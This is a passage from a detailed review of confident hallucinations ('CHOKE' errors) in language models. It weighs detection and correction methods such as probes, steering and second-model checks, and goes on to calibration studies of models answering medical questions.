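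Comparing answers also discards some right ones. Suppose a model knows the answers to 1,000 questions but misses 50 with each of two prompts, including 25 that it answers with the same wrong answer both times. Compared with using one prompt alone, withholding an answer whenever the two prompts disagree removes 25 errors and 25 right answers. The other 25 errors get through because both prompts produce them. A real system would also face questions whose answers the model doesn't know. Repeated answers to those might vary, which would help, or might repeat a falsehood the model has learned.

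Choosing the right answer is harder than noticing a disagreement. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, most paraphrases of a typical recoverable question still led to a wrong answer. A majority vote could therefore keep the wrong answer, so a system should treat disagreement as a reason to check rather than take the most common answer. Those questions had not been through a knowledge test, and CHOKE errors may behave differently.

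Returning to the plain format of the knowledge test would expose every CHOKE error in these experiments, and with greedy decoding it would recover the right answer each time. This result is circular too, but here the circularity favours the remedy, because the researchers kept only questions the models could answer that way. It does suggest a simple experiment, which is to ask a question without the surrounding conversation and see whether the answer changes. This is easy with trivia, but a question about a patient or a contract often depends on the surrounding text, and software that removed the wrong sentence would change the question.

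### Retrieving sources

Another option is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents, adds the passages it finds to the prompt, and has the model answer from them. This is the obvious remedy for missing knowledge. It could also help with CHOKE errors, since a passage naming Scholastic as the American publisher of a Harry Potter book should make "Scholastic" a more probable answer.

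Search could help less in systems that save time by searching only when the model's certainty score is low. The score is high when the model makes a CHOKE error, so these systems would skip the search. Searching for every question avoids this problem but takes longer.

Retrieved text also adds to the prompt, and the CHOKE experiments suggest that even irrelevant additions can make a model give a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. A passage about J.K. Rowling's career might strengthen the association that produces the wrong answer. Legal research tools that use retrieval still make errors, though these can have other causes, such as a search that finds the wrong case.

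The CHOKE experiments do not measure the net result of these effects, because the models had to answer without documents, and Simhi and colleagues leave questions with documents to future work. An experiment could take known CHOKE errors and add a passage that contains the answer, a related passage that does not, or an unrelated passage of the same length. Comparing the three would separate the effect of the information from the effect of adding text.

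### Reasoning before answering

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. For the Harry Potter question, the model might first write that the user wants a publisher, not an author. If CHOKE errors occur because a model gives too little weight to a word like "published", restating the question could prevent some of them. The models in the original experiments could not do this because their answers were limited to ten tokens.

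Reasoning can also make the remaining errors harder to detect. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025) tested three kinds of reasoning prompts: a general request to think step by step, a method that breaks a problem into simpler parts, and one that aims for a short chain of steps. The prompts improved the models' performance but obscured common signs of hallucination. Detection methods that use a model's internal states or ask the model to evaluate itself became less robust.

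A possible reason is that the reasoning settles the answer before the model states it. If a model wrongly writes that the Java Trench is one of the deep trenches of the Pacific, "Pacific" will have a very high probability by the time the model reaches the final line. The probability of the answer's first token then reflects how well the answer fits the reasoning. Any doubt about the answer appeared earlier, when the model first named an ocean. Resampling could still reveal that doubt if it starts from the beginning of the reasoning, but not if it repeats only the final line.

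Reasoning may therefore reduce a model's errors but make the remaining ones harder to detect. Overall, it could increase or reduce CHOKE errors. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* covers hallucinations in general and does not isolate those on questions the model can answer in another format. To measure this effect, researchers would have to repeat the knowledge test and the reworded prompts with reasoning switched on, then compare the number of certain errors per 1,000 known questions with the number for direct answers.

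### Using a second model as a checker

A second model can answer the same question independently, and the system can withhold the answer if the two disagree. The HACK paper supports this approach. When two of the base models both knew the answer to a question, only about one in six to one in four of one model's errors also occurred in the other.

The second model also has to know the answer. Judging by the overlap in what the models know, one model knows the answers to roughly 90% of the questions that another knows on TriviaQA and 78% on Natural Questions. If the second model correctly answers at least three-quarters of the questions it knows among those the first got wrong, it would give the correct answer for about two-thirds of the first model's errors on TriviaQA and nearly 60% on Natural Questions. These estimates are too high if the first model tends to err on obscure facts, which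 the second is less likely to know. But the second model can also expose an error without knowing the answer, by giving a different wrong one.

These figures cover all errors made despite knowledge, not CHOKE errors alone. Confident errors might overlap more between models, for example when several have learned the same strong association between Harry Potter and J.K. Rowling. Cheang and colleagues found that errors of that type were more common for well-known subjects, which appear in any large model's training data. Simhi and colleagues could use their existing data to test whether confident errors overlap more, by measuring the overlap for CHOKE errors only. The three models compared also come from different companies, and two models from one family might share more errors.

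The checker's prompt also matters. If it includes the first model's answer for the checker to judge, a wrong answer may mislead the checker, as the false sample answers misled the base models. A checker that answers first and compares afterwards avoids this influence, but its prompt still contains any misleading text around the original question unless the system removes it. Feng and colleagues, whose self-reflection prompt did poorly on CHOKE errors, designed their main methods around several models working together, but the HACK comparison did not include those methods.

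## What probes of a model's internal activations can detect and correct

Probes use a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, instead of its output. In the HACK comparison, probes detected more CHOKE errors than the sampling, entropy and prompting methods. Simhi and colleagues tested an ordinary probe and one whose training focuses on CHOKE errors. In a separate experiment, they tested whether altering the activations, a technique known as steering, would lead the model to answer correctly.

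### Layers and the residual stream

Mistral-7B has 32 layers, and the list of numbers that they update for each token has 4,096 entries. Each layer updates the list by adding to it:

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + a_l + m_l$$

Here $h_l$ is the token's list after layer $l$. Attention adds $a_l$, and a small neural network called an MLP, which processes each token separately, adds $m_l$. Because layers add to the list instead of replacing it, researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the last token into probabilities for the next token.

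That conversion discards a lot of information. When Mistral is about to answer the Java Trench question, the residual stream at the last token may reflect the trench, the request for an ocean, the instruction to be factual and several candidate answers. A first-token certainty score keeps only the probability of the leading candidate. Two prompts could produce the same score of 0.95 with quite different activations, and a probe might learn which activation pattern usually accompanies a mistake.

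### A classifier for wrong answers

The probe in the HACK paper takes the residual stream after the 15th layer, at the last token. Simhi and colleagues split their examples at random, used half for training and fitted a logistic regression to predict whether an answer is wrong:

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

In this formula, $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ so that wrong answers get high values and right answers get low ones. Suppose $h$ has only two numbers, 1.2 and 0.4, and training has produced weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5. The sum is 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, which the formula turns into a probability of 0.82 that the answer is wrong. With a cut-off of 0.5, the system would withhold the answer.

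The HACK comparison uses layer 15 for every model, following earlier work. That layer is nearly halfway through Llama and Mistral, but little more than a third of the way through Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers. The best token to use may also vary. Orgad, Toker and colleagues found in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2025) that information about whether an answer is right is concentrated in particular tokens, and that using those tokens improves detection. A probe tuned to each model might therefore do better.

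Unlike the certainty and prompting methods, the ordinary probe had a CHOKE-Score only slightly below its other scores. This comparison is less circular than the one for certainty methods, because nobody selected the CHOKE errors by their activations. If the probe had learned only to detect uncertainty, it should have failed on errors made with high certainty. Its steadier performance suggests that the activations contain information about these errors that the certainty scores don't capture.

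It is less clear what that information is. In this experiment the right and wrong answers to a given prompt come from different questions, so a probe could score well by recognising the kind of question a model tends to miss. For example, a model might often get film roles wrong because of remakes, and a probe that learned this would flag "June Lockhart" as readily as "Molly Parker". To rule this out, researchers could use questions that a model answers correctly after one prompt and wrongly after another. Because the question stays the same, a probe that separates the right answers from the wrong ones must be detecting something other than the kind of question.

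Researchers could also compare each CHOKE error with a correct answer that has the same probability. A probe would probably do better than chance but still make many mistakes, as the best classifier did on the associated errors in Cheang and colleagues' experiments.

Besides their access to activations, probes have the advantage of being trained on graded answers to the same kinds of questions, with the same prompts, as in the test. A certainty method uses such answers only to set a threshold, if at all. This training probably explains some of probes' lead over certainty methods, and a company would lose that part of the lead when its users asked about something new.

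### Training on more CHOKE errors

Most errors on known questions are hesitant, so CHOKE errors have relatively little influence on an ordinary probe. Simhi and colleagues tried to correct this by oversampling. They repeated CHOKE errors in the training data until these made up 65% of it, and left the rest of the method unchanged.

This takes a lot of repetition. With the schoolchild's prompt, Mistral made 691 errors on TriviaQA questions it knew. If 17.6% of them count as certain, there are about 122 CHOKE errors, and half of those, 61, would be available for training. If the training data also contained the other errors from that half and as many right answers as distinct errors, each CHOKE error would have to appear about 19 times to make up 65% of the total. Repetition makes the 61 errors count for more but adds no new ones, and the probe has 4,096 weights to fit to them, so it could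 easily learn peculiarities of those questions.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied a similar problem with probes for spam and dishonesty. When they had one to ten examples of what they wanted to detect, adding many ordinary examples worked better on average than balancing the two classes. Adding artificial examples made with the help of a language model could improve a probe about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding too many made it worse. Their tasks and method of adding examples were different, so these results don't show that 65% is too high. They are a reason to try several proportions, though, and the HACK paper gives results for only one.

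Simhi and colleagues report that the tuned probe beat existing general-purpose methods by "1%-5%", but do not specify whether these are percentage points or relative gains. If the best existing method caught 60 of every 100 CHOKE errors, the tuned probe would catch between 61 and 65 if the figures are percentage points, or between 60.6 and 63 if they are relative gains. Percentage points seem more likely because the CHOKE-Score is a share, but the gain is small either way. Simhi and colleagues call it slight and describe these errors as an open challenge.

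The ordinary probe was the strongest competitor, so most of the improvement over certainty and prompting methods came from using activations, and the special training added comparatively little. In the published version of the CHOKE paper, Simhi and colleagues also report that a probing method outperformed existing methods on CHOKE errors. They do not give the size of the gain in the abstract, and the February 2025 version did not include the experiment.

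### Correct answers withheld by the tuned probe

Catching slightly more CHOKE errors could still be worthwhile if it had no downside. Simhi and colleagues expected the extra training to have little effect on overall accuracy. Their charts include accuracy on correct answers, but they don't state in their discussion how many correct answers the tuned probe withholds. There is a reason to think it might withhold more than the ordinary probe.

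In the Mistral example above, the training data for the ordinary probe would be half right answers and half errors. If oversampling then raised CHOKE errors to 65% of the data, right answers would fall to about 19%. Logistic regression gives a higher probability to a class that is more common in training. If the probe could not distinguish CHOKE errors from other errors, the oversampling would multiply its odds of "wrong" by about 4.2 (81 divided by 19). An answer that the ordinary probe rated 20% likely to be wrong would now be rated about 51% likely, and the system would withhold it.

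The tuned probe would then catch more CHOKE errors because it withheld more answers of every kind. Lowering the ordinary probe's cut-off would have the same effect without any new training. This would not apply if the researchers kept right answers at half of the training data and increased CHOKE errors only among the wrong ones, but it is unclear from their description whether they did. The gain of 1% to 5% would be much easier to interpret if both probes withheld the same share of right answers.

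### Transfer between prompts

Simhi and colleagues trained probes with one of their four kinds of prompt and tested them with another, because a probe that worked only after the schoolchild's message would be of little use. They used a linear support vector machine, which also separates two classes with a weighted sum but chooses the weights that leave the widest margin between them. For each kind of prompt, they took up to 1,000 errors on known questions and 1,000 right answers, using 70% for training and 30% for testing.

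Probes trained on a different kind of prompt from the one they were tested on performed within 5% of probes trained and tested on the same kind. This held across the three base models and both datasets. Simhi and colleagues conclude that the errors share an underlying mechanism, whichever kind of prompt causes them.

Another possible explanation for the apparent transfer is that the probe remembered questions from its training data. About half of the errors a model makes with one kind of prompt recur with another, and the paper does not mention keeping questions from one prompt's training data out of another prompt's test data. If they were not kept apart, roughly a third or more of the errors in a test could involve questions that the probe had already seen labelled as errors. Few of the right answers would be repeats, because the researchers drew them from a much larger pool, so remembering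 questions would help the probe tell errors from right answers.

The transfer experiment also didn't separate errors by certainty, and a probe that detected only hesitation would probably work across prompts too. So the result supports using a probe with new prompts on familiar kinds of question, but it doesn't show that the tuned probe keeps its advantage on CHOKE errors when the prompt changes.

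### Transfer between tasks

Orgad and colleagues found that probes trained to detect errors on one dataset often failed on others. They concluded that models have no universal signal for truth and that different tasks involve different signals. Four of the seven researchers also worked on the HACK paper. The two results are compatible because changing the task is a bigger change than changing the prompt. A probe can transfer between prompts on trivia questions and still fail on questions about drug interactions.

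In *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), Kossen, Han and colleagues trained probes to predict semantic entropy from the activations of a single answer, so a system does not need to sample ten answers every time. In their experiments, these probes generalized better to new kinds of data than probes trained directly on whether answers were right or wrong.

However, semantic entropy probes can miss CHOKE errors. The semantic entropy of "J.K. Rowling" in the Harry Potter example was practically zero, so even a perfect semantic entropy probe would classify the answer as safe. A probe trained on right and wrong answers can in principle catch the error, but such probes transferred less well. Nobody has yet shown that one probe can both catch these errors and transfer well.

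### Steering toward the right answer

A probe can only flag an answer, while steering is meant to change it. Simhi and colleagues used steering mainly to check their knowledge labels. Steering gives the model no new information, so it should help more when the model already has the fact than when it doesn't.

They recorded activations at the last token of each answer and averaged them separately for wrong answers ($H_v$) and right ones ($F_v$). The difference between the averages gives a direction from wrong toward right. While the model runs, the method adds a multiple of this difference to its activations:

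$$E_v' = E_v + \alpha(F_v - H_v)$$

$E_v$ is the original activation, $E_v'$ is the altered one, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If one number in the activation averaged 0.3 for wrong answers and 0.5 for right ones, a strength of 5 would add 1.0 to that number.

The researchers applied this to attention heads. Each layer has several heads, which work in parallel and can each use different information from the earlier tokens. Llama and Mistral each have 1,024 heads in total. The researchers altered the 48 whose activations best separated right answers from wrong ones, so they chose the heads using the same kind of classification that a probe performs.

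The results depend heavily on the strength and location of the steering. In trials with Llama on Natural Questions, steering the 48 heads at a strength of 5 corrected 13% of the errors the model made despite knowing the answer and preserved 98% of its right answers. Doubling the strength corrected 29% but preserved only 90%. Steering the MLPs at a strength of 5 corrected 32% and preserved 85%. Steering the residual stream left no correct answers. Simhi and colleagues chose the least disruptive setting, the 48 heads at a strength of 5.

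They ran separate experiments for the two kinds of error and calculated a direction for each. The table gives the results for the realistic prompts. The last two columns give estimates of what would happen if steering were always on, based on the steering results and the error rates reported earlier for those prompts.

| Model and dataset | HK+ errors corrected | HK− errors corrected | Right answers lost | Corrected per 1,000 known questions | Lost per 1,000 known questions |
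|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 21.2% | 4.7% | 1.1% | 8 | 11 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 15.8% | 4.9% | 3.0% | 8 | 29 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 18.5% | 6.3% | 2.6% | 9 | 25 |
| Gemma, Natural Questions | 13.4% | 3.9% | 4.2% | 9 | 39 |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 19.0% | 5.4% | 6.7% | 20 | 60 |
| Mistral, Natural Questions | 23.2% | 5.3% | 4.1% | 21 | 37 |

Across all four kinds of prompt, steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors models made on TriviaQA despite knowing the answer, and 5% to 7% of the errors from missing knowledge. On Natural Questions, it corrected 7% to 23% and 2% to 7%, respectively. Errors made despite knowledge were easier to correct in every combination of model, dataset and prompt. This is good evidence, independent of the model's certainty, that the knowledge test separates two different kinds of error.

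Steering also corrected a few per cent of the errors where the model appeared to lack the knowledge, so *Systematization, Analysis, and Mitigation of LLMs Hallucinations*, a summary of the same research, goes too far in describing it as effective "only" for errors despite knowledge. In some of these cases the model may hold the fact but never state it in the knowledge test, and other corrections may be luck. The gap was smallest for Gemma with the Alice and Bob story on Natural Questions, where steering corrected 7.3% of errors despite knowledge and 4.9% of the others.

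It is also uncertain how much the steering direction matters. When a model knows a fact but answers wrongly, the right answer is often a close second, so almost any disturbance might make it the most probable. Simhi and colleagues do not report a control that steers by the same amount in a random direction, which would show how many errors a disturbance alone corrects. The knowledge labels would still hold either way, because a disturbance can only bring out an answer to which the model already assigns a fairly high probability.

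Steering leaves about four in five errors uncorrected. Worse, the last two columns show that in every row the model would end up with more wrong answers to known questions than before, although the difference for Gemma on TriviaQA is too small to be reliable. This is because models get most known questions right, so losing a small share of right answers outweighs correcting a larger share of errors. These counts exclude unknown questions, where steering would also correct some answers.

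One way around this is to steer only when a probe predicts an error. On Natural Questions, Mistral gives about 92 wrong and 908 right answers per 1,000 known questions. If a probe flagged 75% of the wrong answers and 15% of the right ones (invented rates), and steering worked as well on the flagged answers as on the rest, it would correct about 16 errors and spoil about 6 right answers, a modest net gain.

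Simhi and colleagues did not report steering results by certainty, but CHOKE errors are probably harder to correct than these averages suggest. Suppose steering makes the right answer seven times as probable relative to the wrong one. If the wrong answer started at a probability of 0.5 and the right one at 0.2, the right answer would become the more probable of the two. If they started at 0.99 and 0.005, the wrong answer would remain far more probable, because it began 198 times as probable as the right one. Stronger steering could correct such an error, but the trials with Llama suggest that it would also damage more right answers.

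### Longer answers and larger models

Han, Band and colleagues (2025) tested probes on longer texts and much larger models than those in the CHOKE experiments. Their paper, *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, compared detection methods on open models with up to 405 billion parameters. The probes performed about as well as methods that need many answers from the model, but they needed only one answer and used up to a hundred times less computation.

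*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities* (2025) describes probes that estimate the probability that each token in a long answer belongs to an invented entity, such as a person or a date. With Llama-3.3-70B, these probes did far better than semantic entropy and two token-level certainty measures on open-ended factual questions and on HealthBench, a collection of health conversations. Also training a small set of parameters added to the model, a technique called LoRA, improved detection further. The probes also worked on TriviaQA and maths problems, both of which were unlike their training data.

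The HealthBench result is direct evidence that activations can reveal more than certainty scores do in medical text. But it concerns invented details, and a medical answer can be dangerous without containing any. A test for invented details might miss advice to take a real drug at the wrong time. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities* includes a legal example, in which a probe marks the doubtful parts of an answer about the facts of *Riley v. California*, a 2014 US Supreme Court case. The example shows what such a tool's output would look like to a lawyer, but a single example can't show how often the tool would be right.

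The studies also differ on whether each model needs its own training data. In the HACK paper, Simhi and colleagues note, without giving figures, that a probe was worse at detecting a model's errors when its training data was not specific to that model. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities* reports that annotated answers from one model can train effective probes for others.

The two findings are compatible. An invented court case is still invented regardless of which model wrote it, so researchers can feed the same annotated text to a new model, record its activations and fit a new probe. But whether a wrong answer is an error despite knowledge depends on what that particular model has learned, and different models mostly get different questions wrong. Reusing labels should therefore work better for fabrications in general than for CHOKE errors.

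### Reading one model's answers with another

Using a probe requires access to the model's activations. A company that runs an open model on its own computers has this access. A hospital or law firm that uses a commercial model over the internet normally receives only text, and perhaps some probabilities, so the supplier would have to run the probe.

One possible workaround is to give the finished text to an open model and probe that model's activations. Han and colleagues used probes to assess text from other models through the activations of smaller open ones. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) takes the same approach to answers that are unfaithful to a document the user has supplied. An observer model reads the text once, and a linear probe on its residual stream checks whether the text departs from the source. The method beat others by 5 to 27 points and worked in Gemma-2 models with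 2 to 27 billion parameters, performing consistently in the middle layers. Pushing activations along the direction the probe had found also changed how often a model hallucinated, so the direction plays a causal role in the errors.

For CHOKE errors, an observer has much the same strengths and weaknesses as a second model used as a checker. It also has no access to the first model's internal activations, so it would miss any signal there may be of the switch from Scholastic to J.K. Rowling.

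Checking against a document is easier in one respect, because the observer can use the document as evidence and needs less knowledge of its own. This could suit a legal tool that summarises a judgment, for example, but it would not help if the document was the wrong one.

### False alarms and labels

A probe's usefulness depends on how rare errors are. Mistral gave about 951 right and 49 wrong answers per 1,000 known TriviaQA questions. With the same invented rates as before, a probe would withhold 37 of the wrong answers and 143 of the right ones, so only about one in five withheld answers would be wrong. Users who check a few of these warnings and find no error may start to ignore them. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, nearly half of the warnings would be justified, but the stricter cut-off needed to reach that rate would normally also miss more errors.

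In real use, the model would also face questions it cannot answer in any format. Errors would then be more common, and a larger share of the warnings would be correct, provided the probe could recognise errors caused by missing knowledge. The probes in the HACK comparison were trained on questions whose answers the models knew, so their scores are little evidence of whether they can do this. A working system would need training examples of both questions whose answers the model knows and questions whose answers it doesn't, in proportions close to those it will meet in use.

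Those examples are easy to get for trivia, where a program can compare each answer with a reference. Simhi and colleagues estimate that generating all their datasets and results takes two to four weeks on a single graphics processor. Long answers have no such reference, and *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities* describes its own annotation as expensive. In medicine and law, someone qualified may have to judge whether an answer is right, and for CHOKE errors the developer must also establish what the model knows. Updating the model changes its activations and its mistakes, so the developer would have to refit and retest the probe, and probably collect some new labels.

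## Certainty as a guide to reliability in medicine

To show a CHOKE error in medicine, researchers would have to test whether the model knows the answer, change the question's wording in an irrelevant way, and measure the model's certainty, as in the trivia experiments. Medical studies have done parts of this, mostly with exam questions. Unlike the trivia experiments, they have also measured how often a model is wrong when it is certain, on tests that include questions it can't answer in any format.

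### Where certainty enters clinical use

Language models are already part of clinical work. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych et al., 2025) notes that Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, has deployed GPT-4 to help write messages to patients and clinical notes. Unless the software also shows a confidence score, a doctor checking such a draft can judge the model's certainty only from its tone. The same is true of the growing number of people without medical training who ask chatbots for health advice, a trend described in *MEDHALU* (Agarwal, Jin et al., 2026).

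Sorting answers by a score is more often proposed than practiced. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, suggest that low stated confidence could trigger human review or make the model abstain. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, suggest using token probabilities to pick out answers that need an expert. Neither paper describes a particular hospital doing this.

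A percentage shown beside a diagnosis is easy to mistake for a pre-test probability, which is a doctor's estimate of the chance that a patient has a disease before a test result comes back. A model's token probability also depends on wording, and may be split between two names for the same condition, such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction". Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) warn against this confusion in the subtitle of *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*: "next-word probability is not pre ...".

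### Separating right answers from wrong ones

In early comparisons, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3 answered questions about open-ended patient scenarios. Agreement between 15 repeated answers was generally the best guide to whether an answer was right. Depending on the model, its best AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.79 for diagnosis and from 0.56 to 0.75 for choosing a treatment. When the models stated their confidence as a number, they consistently overstated it. One agreement score ranked answers well but was between 0.8 and 1.0 for nearly all of them, so a doctor could not have read it as the probability that an answer was right.

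Bentegeac and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probability on 2,522 questions from US medical licensing exams. They prompted nine models to give an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. Stated confidence was typically at least 90, and for GPT-3.5 it was typically 100. The AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.51 for Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini to 0.70 for GPT-4o. The AUROC of the answer letter's probability was higher in every model, ranging from 0.71 to 0.87.

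For each model and signal, the researchers chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Their rule, Youden's J, is equivalent to the one Simhi and colleagues used with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table shows what would happen if a hospital let answers above the threshold through and sent the rest to a clinician. Llama's overall accuracy, about 62%, is inferred from its other rates.

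| Per 1,000 exam questions | GPT-4o, stated confidence | GPT-4o, token probability | Llama 3.1-8b, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers let through | 587 | 703 | 394 |
| Wrong answers let through | 29 | 14 | 111 |
| Right answers sent for review | 303 | 187 | 222 |
| Wrong answers sent for review | 81 | 96 | 273 |

For GPT-4o, using token probability sends about 280 answers for review instead of 380 and lets through half as many errors. About 2% of the answers it lets through are wrong. With Llama, a clinician who trusted the model's certain answers would be misled 22% of the time.

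The share of errors that pass the threshold differs less between the two models, at 13% for GPT-4o and 29% for Llama. Across all nine models it ranges from about 10% to 37%, close to the 9% to 43% in the CHOKE experiments, but the errors counted here include those on questions the models could never answer. Llama's certain answers are much less reliable than GPT-4o's mainly because Llama gets more questions wrong overall.

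These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers set the thresholds on the same questions they used to test them. GPT-4o's best threshold for token probability also rounds to 100%, which leaves no room to raise it and catch the remaining errors, since they had some of the highest scores the model gives. A hospital may also lack access to token probabilities, the better signal. The researchers had to leave out Claude and Gemini because their suppliers did not provide them at the time.

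### Stated confidence in newer models

Boie and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 2,000 questions from MedMCQA, a collection based on Indian medical entrance exams. They took 100 questions from each of 20 specialties. Each model explained and gave its answer. The researchers then showed it the question and its answer again and asked it to rate its certainty from 0 to 100.

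They measured calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). This sorts $n$ answers into groups $B_m$ by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight:

$$ECE = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 95% confidence and gets 54 of them right, or 90%. It gives another 40 at 85% confidence and gets 30 right, or 75%. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.05 and 0.10. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its share of the answers, so it is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

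| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 was nearly as accurate as GPT-5 but more overconfident. The error also varied by specialty. Averaged over the models, it was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. A hospital that set one confidence threshold for all departments would therefore get different protection against wrong answers in each.

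The gap between Claude and GPT-5 is too small to be meaningful, since the error varied by 0.02 to 0.03 between specialties within each model. Some error is also unavoidable with 100 questions per specialty. Even a perfectly calibrated model that was 90% confident in every answer would show an error of about 0.024 on average, because it wouldn't get exactly 90 right each time.

Boie and colleagues also overinterpret the measure when they say that an ECE of 0.10 means confidently wrong recommendations in at least one in ten decisions. Gemini 2.5 had an ECE close to 0.10, but only 9.6% of all its answers were wrong, including those given with low confidence. Underconfidence can also produce an ECE of 0.10, for instance when a model assigns 80% confidence to its answers and 90% of them are right. A low ECE also doesn't show that confidence scores can separate right answers from wrong ones. A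 model that assigns 90% confidence to every answer and is right 90% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its scores don't help a clinician choose which answers to check.

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) measures wrong answers above a confidence threshold as a share of all questions, which is closer to what a clinician needs to know. The researchers gave five models 500 MedMCQA questions, first without a note and then with one of three notes. The mildest note warned that some clinical details might be incomplete, and the strongest that the information might be insufficient for a certain diagnosis. The questions and correct answers stayed the same.

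GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 82% and 84% whichever note it saw, and its stated confidence was slightly lower than its accuracy. This is modest evidence that a harmless addition does not greatly affect a newer model, though individual answers may have changed in both directions without moving the average. The abstract describes accuracy falling as uncertainty grows, which doesn't match these results and may refer to a second experiment. In that experiment, the researchers replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Some models chose it, while others kept picking wrong options with high confidence. The test is a little unfair because it removes the right option but none of the information in the question, so a model that knows the right answer might reasonably hesitate to call the information insufficient.

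It is harder to recognise when the evidence in a hospital record doesn't support a firm diagnosis. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, the best off-the-shelf model did so with only 5.7% accuracy. Further training on the task raised accuracy to between 59% and 66%, depending on the model, so the failure seems to be due at least partly to training.

### Familiar cues that lead to a wrong answer

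The CHOKE error about Harry Potter seems to come from a strong association between the books and J.K. Rowling. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 multiple-choice medical questions around associations of this kind for *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*. In each question, a familiar cue suggests an answer that another detail rules out. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner, which usually suggests a bleed in the brain, but the patient was born without a brain.

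The best models, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1, answered between 48% and 52% of the questions correctly. Five physicians averaged 66%. The researchers ran each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by up to ten days between runs, and measured certainty by how well the answers agreed. All four models were overconfident by this measure, and smaller models were more overconfident.

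The researchers also examined the 20 questions that most of the physicians missed. They labeled DeepSeek-R1 "confidently incorrect" on 40% of these, meaning it gave the right answer in at most four of the 15 runs. A model could get this label even if its wrong answers were spread over several options, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model was wrong with high certainty.

It is also unclear whether the models had the knowledge the questions required. At least two of three physicians had to agree that each question was reasonable for a new medical graduate, and the researchers take this as a sign that missing knowledge does not explain the errors. They could have tested this by asking about each fact separately, for example whether someone without a brain can have a brain bleed. If a model answered that correctly but chose the bleed in all 15 runs of the full question, its error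 would come close to a CHOKE error, though the misleading cue is part of the question rather than an irrelevant addition.

### Tone, typos and formatting

Gourabathina and colleagues changed features of patients' messages that should not affect medical advice. They used a little over 200 messages, some written by GPT-4 to resemble those of cancer patients and others taken from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. Their nine changes included typos, extra spaces, all capitals, exclamation marks, an uncertain tone and more colourful language. They also swapped or removed the patient's gender, after excluding conditions where gender matters. Four models replied to each version: GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a medical model.

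The researchers then checked whether the reply told the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other resource. The models used sampling, so their advice sometimes changed even when the message did not. To allow for this, the researchers asked for several replies to the original message and counted only the change beyond that variation.

On average, the changes shifted advice about managing at home in about 7% more cases than repetition alone. Colourful language had the largest effect, at 13%, and capital letters the smallest, at 5%. Advice about seeing a clinician or using a resource shifted less, by about 3%. Many of the shifts were towards less care. Judged against clinicians' answers, models wrongly switched to advising self-management about 4 percentage points more often.

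Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so other errors must have become less common. The two kinds of error affect patients differently, since needless advice to see a doctor wastes an appointment, while wrong advice to stay at home can delay treatment. In a separate test with about 1,300 diagnostic cases, accuracy fell by 7% to 8% on average, whether the model read a written case or took part in a simulated conversation.

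Llama 3 8B rewrote the messages to change their tone and gender, and may have accidentally altered a medical detail. It also classified the advice in every reply. But simple text-editing rules added the typos, spaces and capitals, and these also shifted self-management advice by 5% to 7%. Some changes in tone may deserve a different response, since a frightened message can be a reason for a doctor to see someone. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), which compares models with clinicians on cases altered in gender, style and format, notes that some formats may hide or play down clinical information. Clinicians' decisions are therefore a fairer standard than perfect consistency.

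False statements in a prompt affect models differently from irrelevant ones. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), four models correctly classified a tweet in favour of a vaccine, but all four got it wrong after the researchers inserted a claim disparaging vaccine immunity. Adding a weakly related claim to a biomedical research question changed three models' answers from "yes" to "maybe". "Maybe" did not match the reference answer, but it at least expressed doubt.

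### When the right option disappears

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took questions from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing questions, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 questions. Six models answered both versions, reasoning step by step.

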